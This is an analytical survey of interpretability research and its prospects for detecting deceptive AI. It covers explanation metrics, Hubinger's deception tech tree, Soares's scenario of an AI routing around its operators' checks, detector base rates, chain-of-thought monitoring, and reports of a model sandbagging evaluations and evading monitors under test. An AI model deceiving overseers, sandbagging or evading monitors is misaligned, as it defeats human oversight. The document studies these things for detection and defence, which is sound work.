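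Requiring an explanation of a large model to fit in a paragraph is too strict. No engineer memorizes an operating system's source code, but engineers can look up the parts they need. A short explanation also doesn't always imply that a smaller model could do the same job. One sentence can explain how a telephone directory works, but nobody can shorten its thousands of pages to a sentence, because the names and numbers follow no pattern. If much of a large model consists of stored facts, researchers might be able to describe how it stores and retrieves them without listing them all.

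A compressed account of a large model can still miss rare cases, just as a description of how a phone directory is organized won't reveal a wrong number on page 600. In a safety audit, the rare case may be what matters. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how widespread the dangerous behavior is. A compressed account might include a general mechanism for deceiving people that the model uses in many situations, but it probably would not include an isolated exception.

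In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that biologists have made great progress with complex systems by studying them at several levels of abstraction, and that researchers have much better access to a neural network than to a cell. He also points to models that turned out to be tidier than anyone had reason to expect. Some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. In Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations. These examples show that parts of a large model can have short explanations, but we learn little from them about the parts that don't. Ho, whose company depends on the field's success, admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

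Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to study models' internals, but through representation engineering, which finds and steers patterns across many neurons that represent traits such as honesty. They note that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so its individual parts may reveal less than their overall organisation. But a single pattern for honesty compresses the model even more than a circuit diagram does, and it too may miss the rare cases. The objection about lost detail therefore also applies to representation engineering, so the case for it has to be that it controls behaviour well in tests.

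### The share of performance explained

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue that Oliver Habryka moderated, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research pressed Nanda on how much researchers had explained. Researchers usually measure this by replacing part of the model with their explanation of it. If the explanation states a rule, for instance, they can write a short program that follows the rule and use its output in place of the part's own. They then compare the model's loss with and without the replacement. Loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next.

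share explained = (L_removed − L_explanation) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the intact model. L_removed is the loss after the researcher removes the part, often by replacing its output with its average value. L_explanation is the loss after the researcher replaces the part with the explanation.

Suppose these losses are 2.0 for the full model, 10 with the part removed and 2.4 with the explanation. The share explained is then (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 7.6 / 8, or 95%. But most of the drop from 10 to 2.0 may come from things any decent language model learns, such as which words are common and how grammar works. A much weaker model might also have a loss of 2.4, in which case the explanation might leave out everything the full model can do that the weaker one can't.

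Shlegeris made this point with real models. He said that on a scale that starts from removing parts in this way, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, is already most of the way to GPT-4. Nanda suggested instead measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation recovers. In the example above, this replaces the 10 with the weaker model's 2.4, and the score falls from 95% to zero. An explanation with a loss of 2.1 would score almost 99% on the original scale and 75% on the new one. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the measure, and that somebody still has to decide what score is high enough.

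Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of a whole large model would need to score 98–99%. He thought that an explanation scoring below about 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, so one that scored 90% might cover only abilities that had never been a safety concern. He called this "napkin math" and said he should double-check the numbers.

Existing explanations fell well short of his standard, even for single components. Nanda's best example was an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, in GPT-2 small. It appears to make the model less likely to repeat a word that has already appeared. Nanda said this explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the loss, or 30–40% under a more specific version. For the induction heads discussed in the previous section, Shlegeris guessed that a program doing strict induction would recover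 perhaps 10–20%, and Greenblatt said this roughly matched Redwood's experiments. The speakers gave all these figures from memory in conversation.

Researchers also have to guard against explanations that score well for trivial reasons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to single weights, in models trained so that most weights are zero. For each weight, the researchers propose a rule for when it matters, set the weight to zero wherever the rule doesn't hold, and measure how much of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely is recovered. A rule that held everywhere would score 100% and explain nothing, so they reject any rule that holds at more than half of the positions in the text. If removing the weight barely changes the loss, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score can exceed 100%,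 so the researchers mark such results as unreliable.

A high score also doesn't show that the explanation uses the same variables the model computes with. In a comment on the dialogue, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws a shape from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder applied to the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because their combinations of numbers are common in the data. But the drawing algorithm doesn't use the concept of a giraffe, and it would draw a unicorn if given the right fifty numbers. A list of animals could therefore reproduce the activations well and still mislead anyone trying to predict what the network would do with an animal it had never drawn.

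Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought this worry was less serious for language models, which do a huge number of different tasks but only about one at a time, so a sparse description suits them better. Sam Marks reported that he and his collaborators had trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and on a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. The autoencoders for the random copy were much worse, and their most interesting features mostly responded to single words. This suggests that the trained model's features usually reflect something it has learned, though it doesn't show that the model computes with them.

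### Whether partial understanding is enough

Nanda found Greenblatt's comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, and said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that the field needed 99%. He doubted that it did. He thought GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a few crucial places where it was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, and that an explanation might cover one of those places while leaving out much clutter. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but said the overall score could not show whether it had.

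Nanda also suspected that a flaw in the test caused some of the missing performance. When researchers replace a component's output with an average, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Some components also partly cancel others, so altering one can disrupt the rest, and the loss may rise even if the explanation is correct. Shlegeris asked why Nanda blamed the test when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation to remove errors caused by a bad fit. But the retrained layers might learn to compute what the explanation leaves out, which would make the explanation look more complete than it is.

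In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one of the sceptics listed several other ways interpretability might be useful without a 99% explanation, and raised a doubt about each. Researchers might explain only the components that matter for safety, but it seems hard to explain those thoroughly without understanding the components they interact with. They might also try to explain performance on tasks where a strong model does far better than a weak one. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation good enough to solve 40% must contain something the weaker model lacks. The sceptic expected this to be about as difficult as reaching 98% on ordinary text.

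Shlegeris proposed a similar experiment for Nanda's MATS scholars. They would extract an explanation from a large model, add it to a small one, and see whether it closed 80% of the gap between the two models on a task the small model could not do. He and Greenblatt expected this to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic either. Still, it is a better test than the usual score, because an explanation passes only if it captures part of what makes the large model better.

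Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, is the strongest advocate of near-complete understanding in the recent debate. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written in late 2025, he compares outside testing to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form a wrong picture. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expects examining a model's internals to have the same advantage when two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour. He also argues that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety technique works are more likely to notice that a new design will break it.

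Gao agrees that the field's explanations are far from complete. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He regards this as a sign that the field has room to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a simple sentence, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

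Gao acknowledges an important limitation of this comparison. His team trains new models from scratch to have few connections, while the 2022 researchers explained a model that already existed. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models, and suggests that the field aim for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the 2018 model that began OpenAI's GPT series. He writes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

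A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether the goal was coherent, since no person can hold all of a large model's detail in mind. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. If reasonably well-supported answers are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, so much of the disagreement is more about whether complete understanding is a useful target than about which experiments to run next.

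Another commenter gave a better reason to keep the higher target. Training against a warning sign can teach a model to hide it, so developers may need a deeper understanding to correct the cause. But the commenter assumed that a promising line of work could get ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

### Whether it will come in time

Amodei was more hopeful about timing in his April 2025 essay. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He called this an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high chance of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 appears to be a lower standard, though Amodei does not explain how the two relate.

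In the same essay he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the reliable scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems that most need it. Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He argued for export controls on advanced chips partly because a lead of one or two years over China might let democratic countries delay the most powerful systems until the tools were ready. However, a two-year delay would be too short even if the scan arrived only three years late. He also stressed that the race isn't all-or-nothing, since each advance helps researchers find more problems.

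Companies kept releasing markedly stronger models through 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that methods for explaining models have lagged behind capabilities. They warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. They also say it remains unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

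One of the most complete recent attempts to take apart a whole language model comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They work on the weights directly, which avoids the problem of the giraffe features. Their method splits each table of weights W into a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + **u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the incoming activations along one direction, **v**, and writes its result along another, **u**. Training looks for pieces of which only a few matter on any given input, so that the rest can be removed without changing the output. An adversarial procedure checks this by searching for the combination of removals that changes the output most. The researchers could interpret many of the pieces, and they rewrote by hand the part the model used to predict emotions.

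The original model had a loss of 2.71. The version built from the pieces had a loss between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on the test. If the loss with everything removed is 10, as in the earlier example, even the worst of these results scores about 96%. Bushnaq and colleagues also report how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, as Greenblatt had recommended in 2023. By that measure, the lowest result is only about 8% of the original's training compute. They cite 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder inserted at a single layer. Both measures track how well the substitute performs, and a person would still have to understand the pieces or features to have an explanation.

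The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. GPT-1 had about 117 million. Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind built in 2022, had 70 billion, about a thousand times as many as the model in the study.

Under a stricter definition of understanding, the field is much further behind. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, released a set of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as a challenge to ambitious interpretability. ARC counts something as an explanation only if it lets researchers work out a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. ARC also adds up every fact researchers had to check along the way, counting each yes-or-no check as one bit. It considers a network fully understood if this total, plus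 whatever remains surprising about the accuracy, is no greater than the number of bits that training used to select the network.

ARC's most-studied networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, a network with 10 parameters makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's researchers derived this error rate almost exactly from the weights, using about 40 bits. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but they do not fully understand it. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a slightly larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons are densely connected, and the researchers could not predict its accuracy as efficiently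 as they could measure it on random examples.

Current language models can easily do the tasks in this collection, so ARC thinks researchers practically have to understand the small networks fully before they can fully understand a language model. On this evidence, a complete explanation of a leading commercial model by 2027 looks very unlikely. Anthropic's target for that year, to reliably detect most model problems, is less demanding. A tool might do this even if its users understand only a small part of the model, as doctors use scans without a full theory of the brain.

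Automation is probably the best hope for much faster progress. Goodfire already uses AI agents for interpretability research, and Ho expects language models to take over the tedious work of sorting and labelling a model's parts. But the same agents can speed up the development of stronger models, so automation helps in Amodei's race only if it speeds up interpretability more. Researchers would also need a way to check an agent's explanation without simply trusting another AI system. ARC's networks could provide an easy first test, because anyone can compare the accuracy an explanation predicts with the network's actual accuracy.

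## Whether looking inside a model can reveal deception

The most common reason for doing interpretability research is that it might reveal deception. A deception detector would not need a full explanation of the model, so it might work even if near-complete understanding is unattainable. But it faces its own objections, and better tools would not resolve all of them.

### Why ordinary tests can miss it

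Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes factual mistakes. They also exclude flattery, even though it misleads people, because developers can measure it from behaviour and train it away. A strategic deceiver, however, might pass all of the developers' tests if it recognised them. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, concludes that without reliable detection nobody can trust evaluations to reflect a model's real dispositions.

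Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described two ways to get evidence of deceptive alignment in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022). One is to find a situation in which the model behaves differently because it believes oversight is lax. This requires developers to fool their own model, which gets harder as models become more capable. A change in behaviour is also open to interpretation. A commenter remarked that he acts differently around his boss than alone at home, without pretending to be anything. Hubinger agreed that he had put the point too strongly, but thought a model with goals it pursued only when unobserved would still be dangerous.

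The other way is to find the deception inside the model before it acts. Hubinger thought this would be ideal but would take fairly advanced interpretability tools, which "we might not ever actually get".

### What a detector would have to find

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop. A dog that whines to be let out, then only plays in the garden, may have learned that whining opens doors without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because she expects it to change what her opponent believes. Safety researchers worry most about models that resemble the poker player, but many laboratory examples may be closer to the dog. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably giving a learned response, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

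One can tell the two apart by changing what the target believes and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably following a habit.

A detector also needs something consistent to detect. In the easiest case, the model has a feature that is active whenever it deceives, or one that tracks whether a statement is true. A detector could compare the second kind with what the model says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda imagine the opposite extreme, a model that is only a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be lies, but the table would store them the same way as the honest ones.

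They also describe a more realistic hard case. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. Opponents can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may have no component for them, because each one comes from a general search for good moves. They don't think language models work quite like this, but the example shows that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

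Researchers could instead build a detector for any statement the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce in the laboratory, and most deception involves them. Researchers would still need a way to determine what the model believes. The detector would also miss a model that misled people with true statements, or that told them whatever they wanted to hear without keeping track of whether it was true.

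### Hubinger's eight levels

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger tried to lay out the steps toward tools that could handle deception. His main distinction is between best-case and worst-case transparency. Researchers have best-case transparency when they can pick out and explain some part of a model, and worst-case transparency when they can say whether a property exists anywhere in the model. Detecting deceptive alignment requires the worst-case kind, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that nobody can reproduce in a test.

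| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Understand how and why those parts developed during training |
| 3 | Train a model on a tool's readings of particular parts, with the readings staying accurate |
| 4 | Find out whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not deceptive |
| 5 | Explain how such a property developed during training |
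| 6 | Reliably train a model that is not deceptive to have, or lack, such a property |
| 7 | Detect deceptive alignment as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it |
| 8 | Train the deception out of a deceptive model |

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie used this scale to argue that auditing for deception was out of reach. He wrote that only levels 7 and 8 offered any way to combat deception, that the field had reached level 2, and that researchers had already got negative results at level 4.

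Segerie left out Hubinger's hope for level 6, which was that researchers could check for a precursor that deception requires and keep it from developing, for instance by ensuring that a model plans only a short way ahead. They would then never have to examine a deceptive model. This works only if the model cannot become deceptive without the precursor, and Hubinger warned that a short-sighted model might still cooperate with later versions of itself. But he considered level 6 the point at which solving alignment would come "solidly within reach", so it is wrong to say that nothing below level 7 would help. Segerie placed the field four levels lower, at level 2.

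Hubinger expected level 7 to be harder than level 6 because the tools must withstand a model that could be as clever as the researchers. At level 6 they must withstand the training algorithm, which makes small, local changes that researchers might be able to follow. He acknowledged that level 6 could instead be harder, since the training algorithm has more direct access to the model's internals and usually far more computing power.

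The tools at levels 4 and 5 of the scale work only on models that are not deceptive, but an auditor with no better tools cannot tell whether a model is deceptive.

### Deception without a deceptive part

Segerie quotes a footnote in which Hubinger argues that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, but might still do so if the chance came. It could behave well simply because it reasons that this is a good general strategy whenever someone is clearly in charge.

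This is a serious problem for an audit before release, which would be searching for a plan that doesn't exist yet. It is less of a problem for a monitor that runs while the model is in use, because the model would have to start planning at some point. The monitor would then have to recognise the plan and flag it before the model carries it out.

Segerie also cites Nate Soares's argument about what Soares calls "deep deceptiveness". Soares imagines an AI system that designs laboratory experiments, and whose developers have trained it to avoid any thought of deceiving them. Checks by the human operators slow its work. The system treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle, applies problem-solving habits that worked elsewhere, and arrives at a plan that gets round the operators, although no single step was about misleading anyone. The developers cannot train those habits away without making the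 system much less capable.

Soares calls his own story unlikely and far too specific. His underlying claim is that if deceiving people would further a system's goals, that is a fact about the world that a good enough reasoner will keep discovering. He sees two solutions, which are to build a system whose goals deception would not serve or to make sure that it never puts its thoughts together in a way that leads to deception. He doesn't rule out the second, but thinks it requires a much deeper understanding of the system than people expect. He also warns that success with early systems would be weak evidence about later ones, which can combine more abstract ideas.

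His argument is strongest against a detector that looks for a particular bad component. A detector could in principle predict what the operators would end up believing if the system carried out its plan, but that requires knowledge of the operators as well as the model. Nanda has guessed that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the tidier part of a model's structure rather than its long tail of odd special cases. If so, a detector would have something to find, though he said he couldn't be sure.

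### Concealment and the problem of proving a negative

Training against a detector can teach a model to hide from it, so levels 3, 6 and 8 of Hubinger's scale require tools that stay accurate under training. In 2022 he called progress even on level 3 "essentially nonexistent".

Keeping the detector out of the training objective only partly solves this. If a developer audits a model, finds deception, and keeps changing the training until an audit comes back clean, they have selected for models that pass the audit. Hubinger argued that there would then be no reason to believe the deception was gone rather than undetectable. He thought finding deception would be more useful as a reason to switch to a very different way of building models. Each round of repairs makes the next clean result less informative, though this objection doesn't weaken the case for building a detector.

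An audit that finds no deception is hard to interpret, even if it is the first audit. In a personal post in May 2025, Nanda asked how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. He was more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that failing to show it "tells us little".

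To get around this problem, one commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another commenter accepted this in principle but said that existing explanations fell far short of what this would require, even for tiny parts of models. Nanda objected that an apparent explanation can include things nobody has understood, such as the exact strengths of the features. He also did not know what might emerge from many small rules that each made sense on their own.

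### The shortage of known cases

To find out how often a deception detector is right, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples, and that this shortage is the main obstacle to progress. It affects black-box detectors too.

One difficulty is that a model that appears to be deceiving may be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but it could equally be fiction, in which nobody is deceived. When researchers asked Gemini who was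 most likely to have written such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or AI engineers, which it seldom did for a comparison set of real prompts.

A model may also give a wrong answer because it interprets the prompt as calling for one. In one experiment, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help make a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to volunteer this. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think Gemma was probably seeking a compromise between refusing and obeying, but they say it may have been trying to deceive the user and doing it badly.

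Prompts can change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the MASK characters. So a model that contradicts itself across two conversations has not necessarily lied in either.

Biologists can usually assume that an animal has a motive such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. Nobody knows what goals, if any, to assume for a language model, so both its beliefs and its goals are uncertain. In plain conversation, it also takes no actions that could contradict its words. Models that write software or use other tools do act, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think these models may provide better evidence.

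Researchers can plant a false belief or a hidden goal through further training, but they must then show that the model really holds it. They could also train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that nobody could currently tell whether this had worked, though they don't claim that it would fail. They add that a developer would want to know whether the detector works before pausing a release because of its warning.

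### What an imperfect detector is worth

The rarity of deception matters as much as the detector's accuracy. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 95% of deceptive models but also raises a false alarm on 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are deceptive and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are correct is

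95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

so the detector is right about 2% of the time it fires. If 1 model in 5 were deceptive, the same detector would be right about 83% of the time. Nobody knows the true proportion.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the first example, it raises the chance of deception from 0.1% to almost 2%, which may justify a closer look. If a second check had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 27% of the models flagged by both would be deceptive. But requiring both flags would catch only 90 of the 100 deceptive models. A clean result from the first detector would lower the chance of deception to about 1 in 19,000. All these figures assume that someone has measured the 95% accuracy, which requires labelled cases that researchers lack.

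In his May 2025 post, Nanda argued for treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He did not expect current research, on internals or otherwise, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people). He made an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, which he felt unable to predict. By "highly reliable" he meant perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he was unsure of the best definition. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to such reliability, but now thought that people who held this view judged black-box methods more strictly than interpretability, whose tools also make errors and miss things.

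Nanda still considered interpretability worth the investment, because a second signal helps if its errors differ from those of the first. For two monitors,

share missed by both = (share missed by A) × (share of those that B also misses)

Suppose monitor A misses 20% of cases and monitor B misses 30%. If their errors are independent, B misses 30% of the cases that A misses, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. If B misses every case that A misses, together they miss 20%, the same as A alone. Even with independent errors, it would take five monitors that each miss 20% to bring the combined miss rate below 0.1%.

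The overlap between the errors of two real monitors is therefore crucial, and an internal detector's errors are not necessarily independent of a black-box monitor's. If researchers train a probe on examples in which the model wrote down its intention to deceive, the probe may learn to recognise explicit talk of deception. It would then tend to fail in the same cases as a monitor that reads the text.

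Nanda suggested using probes as a first check that takes few resources and triggers a more intensive one. He also thought studying a model's internals could make behavioural tests more informative and help explain strange behaviour. He expected most of the benefit to come from systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent. Interpretability was probably not his first choice for these systems, and he named reading the chain of thought as an easier gain.

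A commenter who worked on AI control, which aims to keep even a hostile model from doing harm, agreed with most of the post. The commenter added that developers might also need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, or to safely use a model they know is deceptive, and thought interpretability did not obviously help with either.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Segerie had proposed the same alternative in 2023. He did not believe that a network could plan a takeover in a single pass through its layers. He thought the first AI systems with roughly human abilities would have to write out some of their reasoning, and that monitoring this text would be much easier than probing the internals. He put the chance that models would reason in mostly understandable text at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, put it at 20%. Segerie also wanted regulation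 and technical work to make models reason this way. He expected that if a company announced it had discovered deception in a model, it would most likely have found it through ordinary prompting.

Evidence up to 2025 mostly supported his view. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that on sufficiently hard tasks, models need the chain of thought to do the computation, so they have to reveal their reasoning. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda report that the most sophisticated deception they knew of in existing models still relied on written reasoning. They add that this may partly reflect what researchers can measure, since unwritten deception is harder to notice. They also point out that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

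Researchers from several leading developers and safety organisations nevertheless saw promise in monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in words. In a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity". Their co-authors included Nanda, Hendrycks, Shah and Shlegeris, who disagree about much else in this dispute. The opportunity is fragile because a developer could lose it by changing the rewards used in training, or by adopting a design in which the model reasons in internal numbers instead of words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that developers who base a safety argument on this written reasoning must also show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe without it.

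OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The news site Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

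When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of the model concealing its reasoning inside unrelated text. The results therefore don't show that Astra deceives anyone of its own accord.

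OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less could receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

The cause of the decline is less clear. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before writing the next word. Forkast blames this design for making the model's reasoning harder to read. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed mainly feared that Astra would set a precedent and that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily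 think the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo noted that Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 paper that called the opportunity fragile.

Segerie's alternative is still in use. OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought and describes keeping it readable as a core goal of its research. But Segerie preferred this approach mainly because reading text would be much easier than reading activations, and that advantage shrank in OpenAI's most capable model. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment "beyond examining the model's chain of thought", which could mean interpretability or better behavioural tests. The commenter on Nanda's post had expected something like this in 2025, and said that his group's work on control had basically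 assumed from the start that nobody could read the reasoning.

If researchers could no longer read models' reasoning, internal detectors would be more valuable but also harder to build. Researchers' clearest examples of strategic deception are those in which a model wrote down what it intended to do. Without such statements, they would have fewer cases for training and testing probes.

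## Experiments comparing interpretability tools with simpler methods

The obvious way to choose between reading a model's activations and testing its behaviour is to try both on the same task. Casper called for such comparisons in his 2023 sequence of posts. He saw AI safety as fundamentally an engineering problem. He argued that if interpretability was helping, engineers working on alignment would be using its tools, but they mostly weren't. He wanted researchers to judge a tool by whether it beat the alternatives on a task that engineers already cared about. He mainly had fairly simple debugging in mind, and he still considered purely exploratory work good and necessary.

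Casper also helped build a test of this kind, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). It checks whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden behaviours trained into a network and triggered by a particular input. Whoever plants a Trojan knows what a good tool should find. Researchers studying an ordinary network have no known answer to check against, so they can't easily tell a correct explanation from an attractive one.

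### Techniques that failed later checks

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that interpretability findings have routinely caused excitement and that none has held up over time. Their earliest example is feature visualisation, a 2015 method for finding the images that most strongly activate a single neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to respond to recognisable things such as whiskers. But many responded to several unrelated things, and the images that researchers had not hand-picked were often too strange to match with any concept.

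Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. In a 2020 paper, researchers set some of a model's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could not have been showing what those layers had learned.

Researchers found a similar problem in language models. They collected the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early model from Google, and saw a clear pattern. When they repeated the search on different texts, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence.

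In the last example, a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, researchers worked intensively for months to identify a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those neurons performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

The saliency maps and the BERT pattern misled people about what the models were doing, whereas the Chinchilla study took a great deal of work but produced a partial explanation. None of the four checks answers Casper's question, because none compares the technique with a simpler way of doing a practical job. Researchers began to make such comparisons on a large scale with sparse autoencoders.

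### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already let researchers do something new. The team chose the task of recognising harmful requests from users, where it thought SAEs had an advantage. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get round a model's safeguards.

A standard linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

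The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and contained different jailbreaks. The team also made some harmless prompts look harmful. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while a test prompt might ask the model to repeat such a request in capital letters.

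The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With around twenty features, an SAE probe handled new prompts of the kind it was trained on well, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

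Some of the loss came from the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the original activations. The part the SAE missed evidently contained information about harmful intent that mattered more on unfamiliar prompts.

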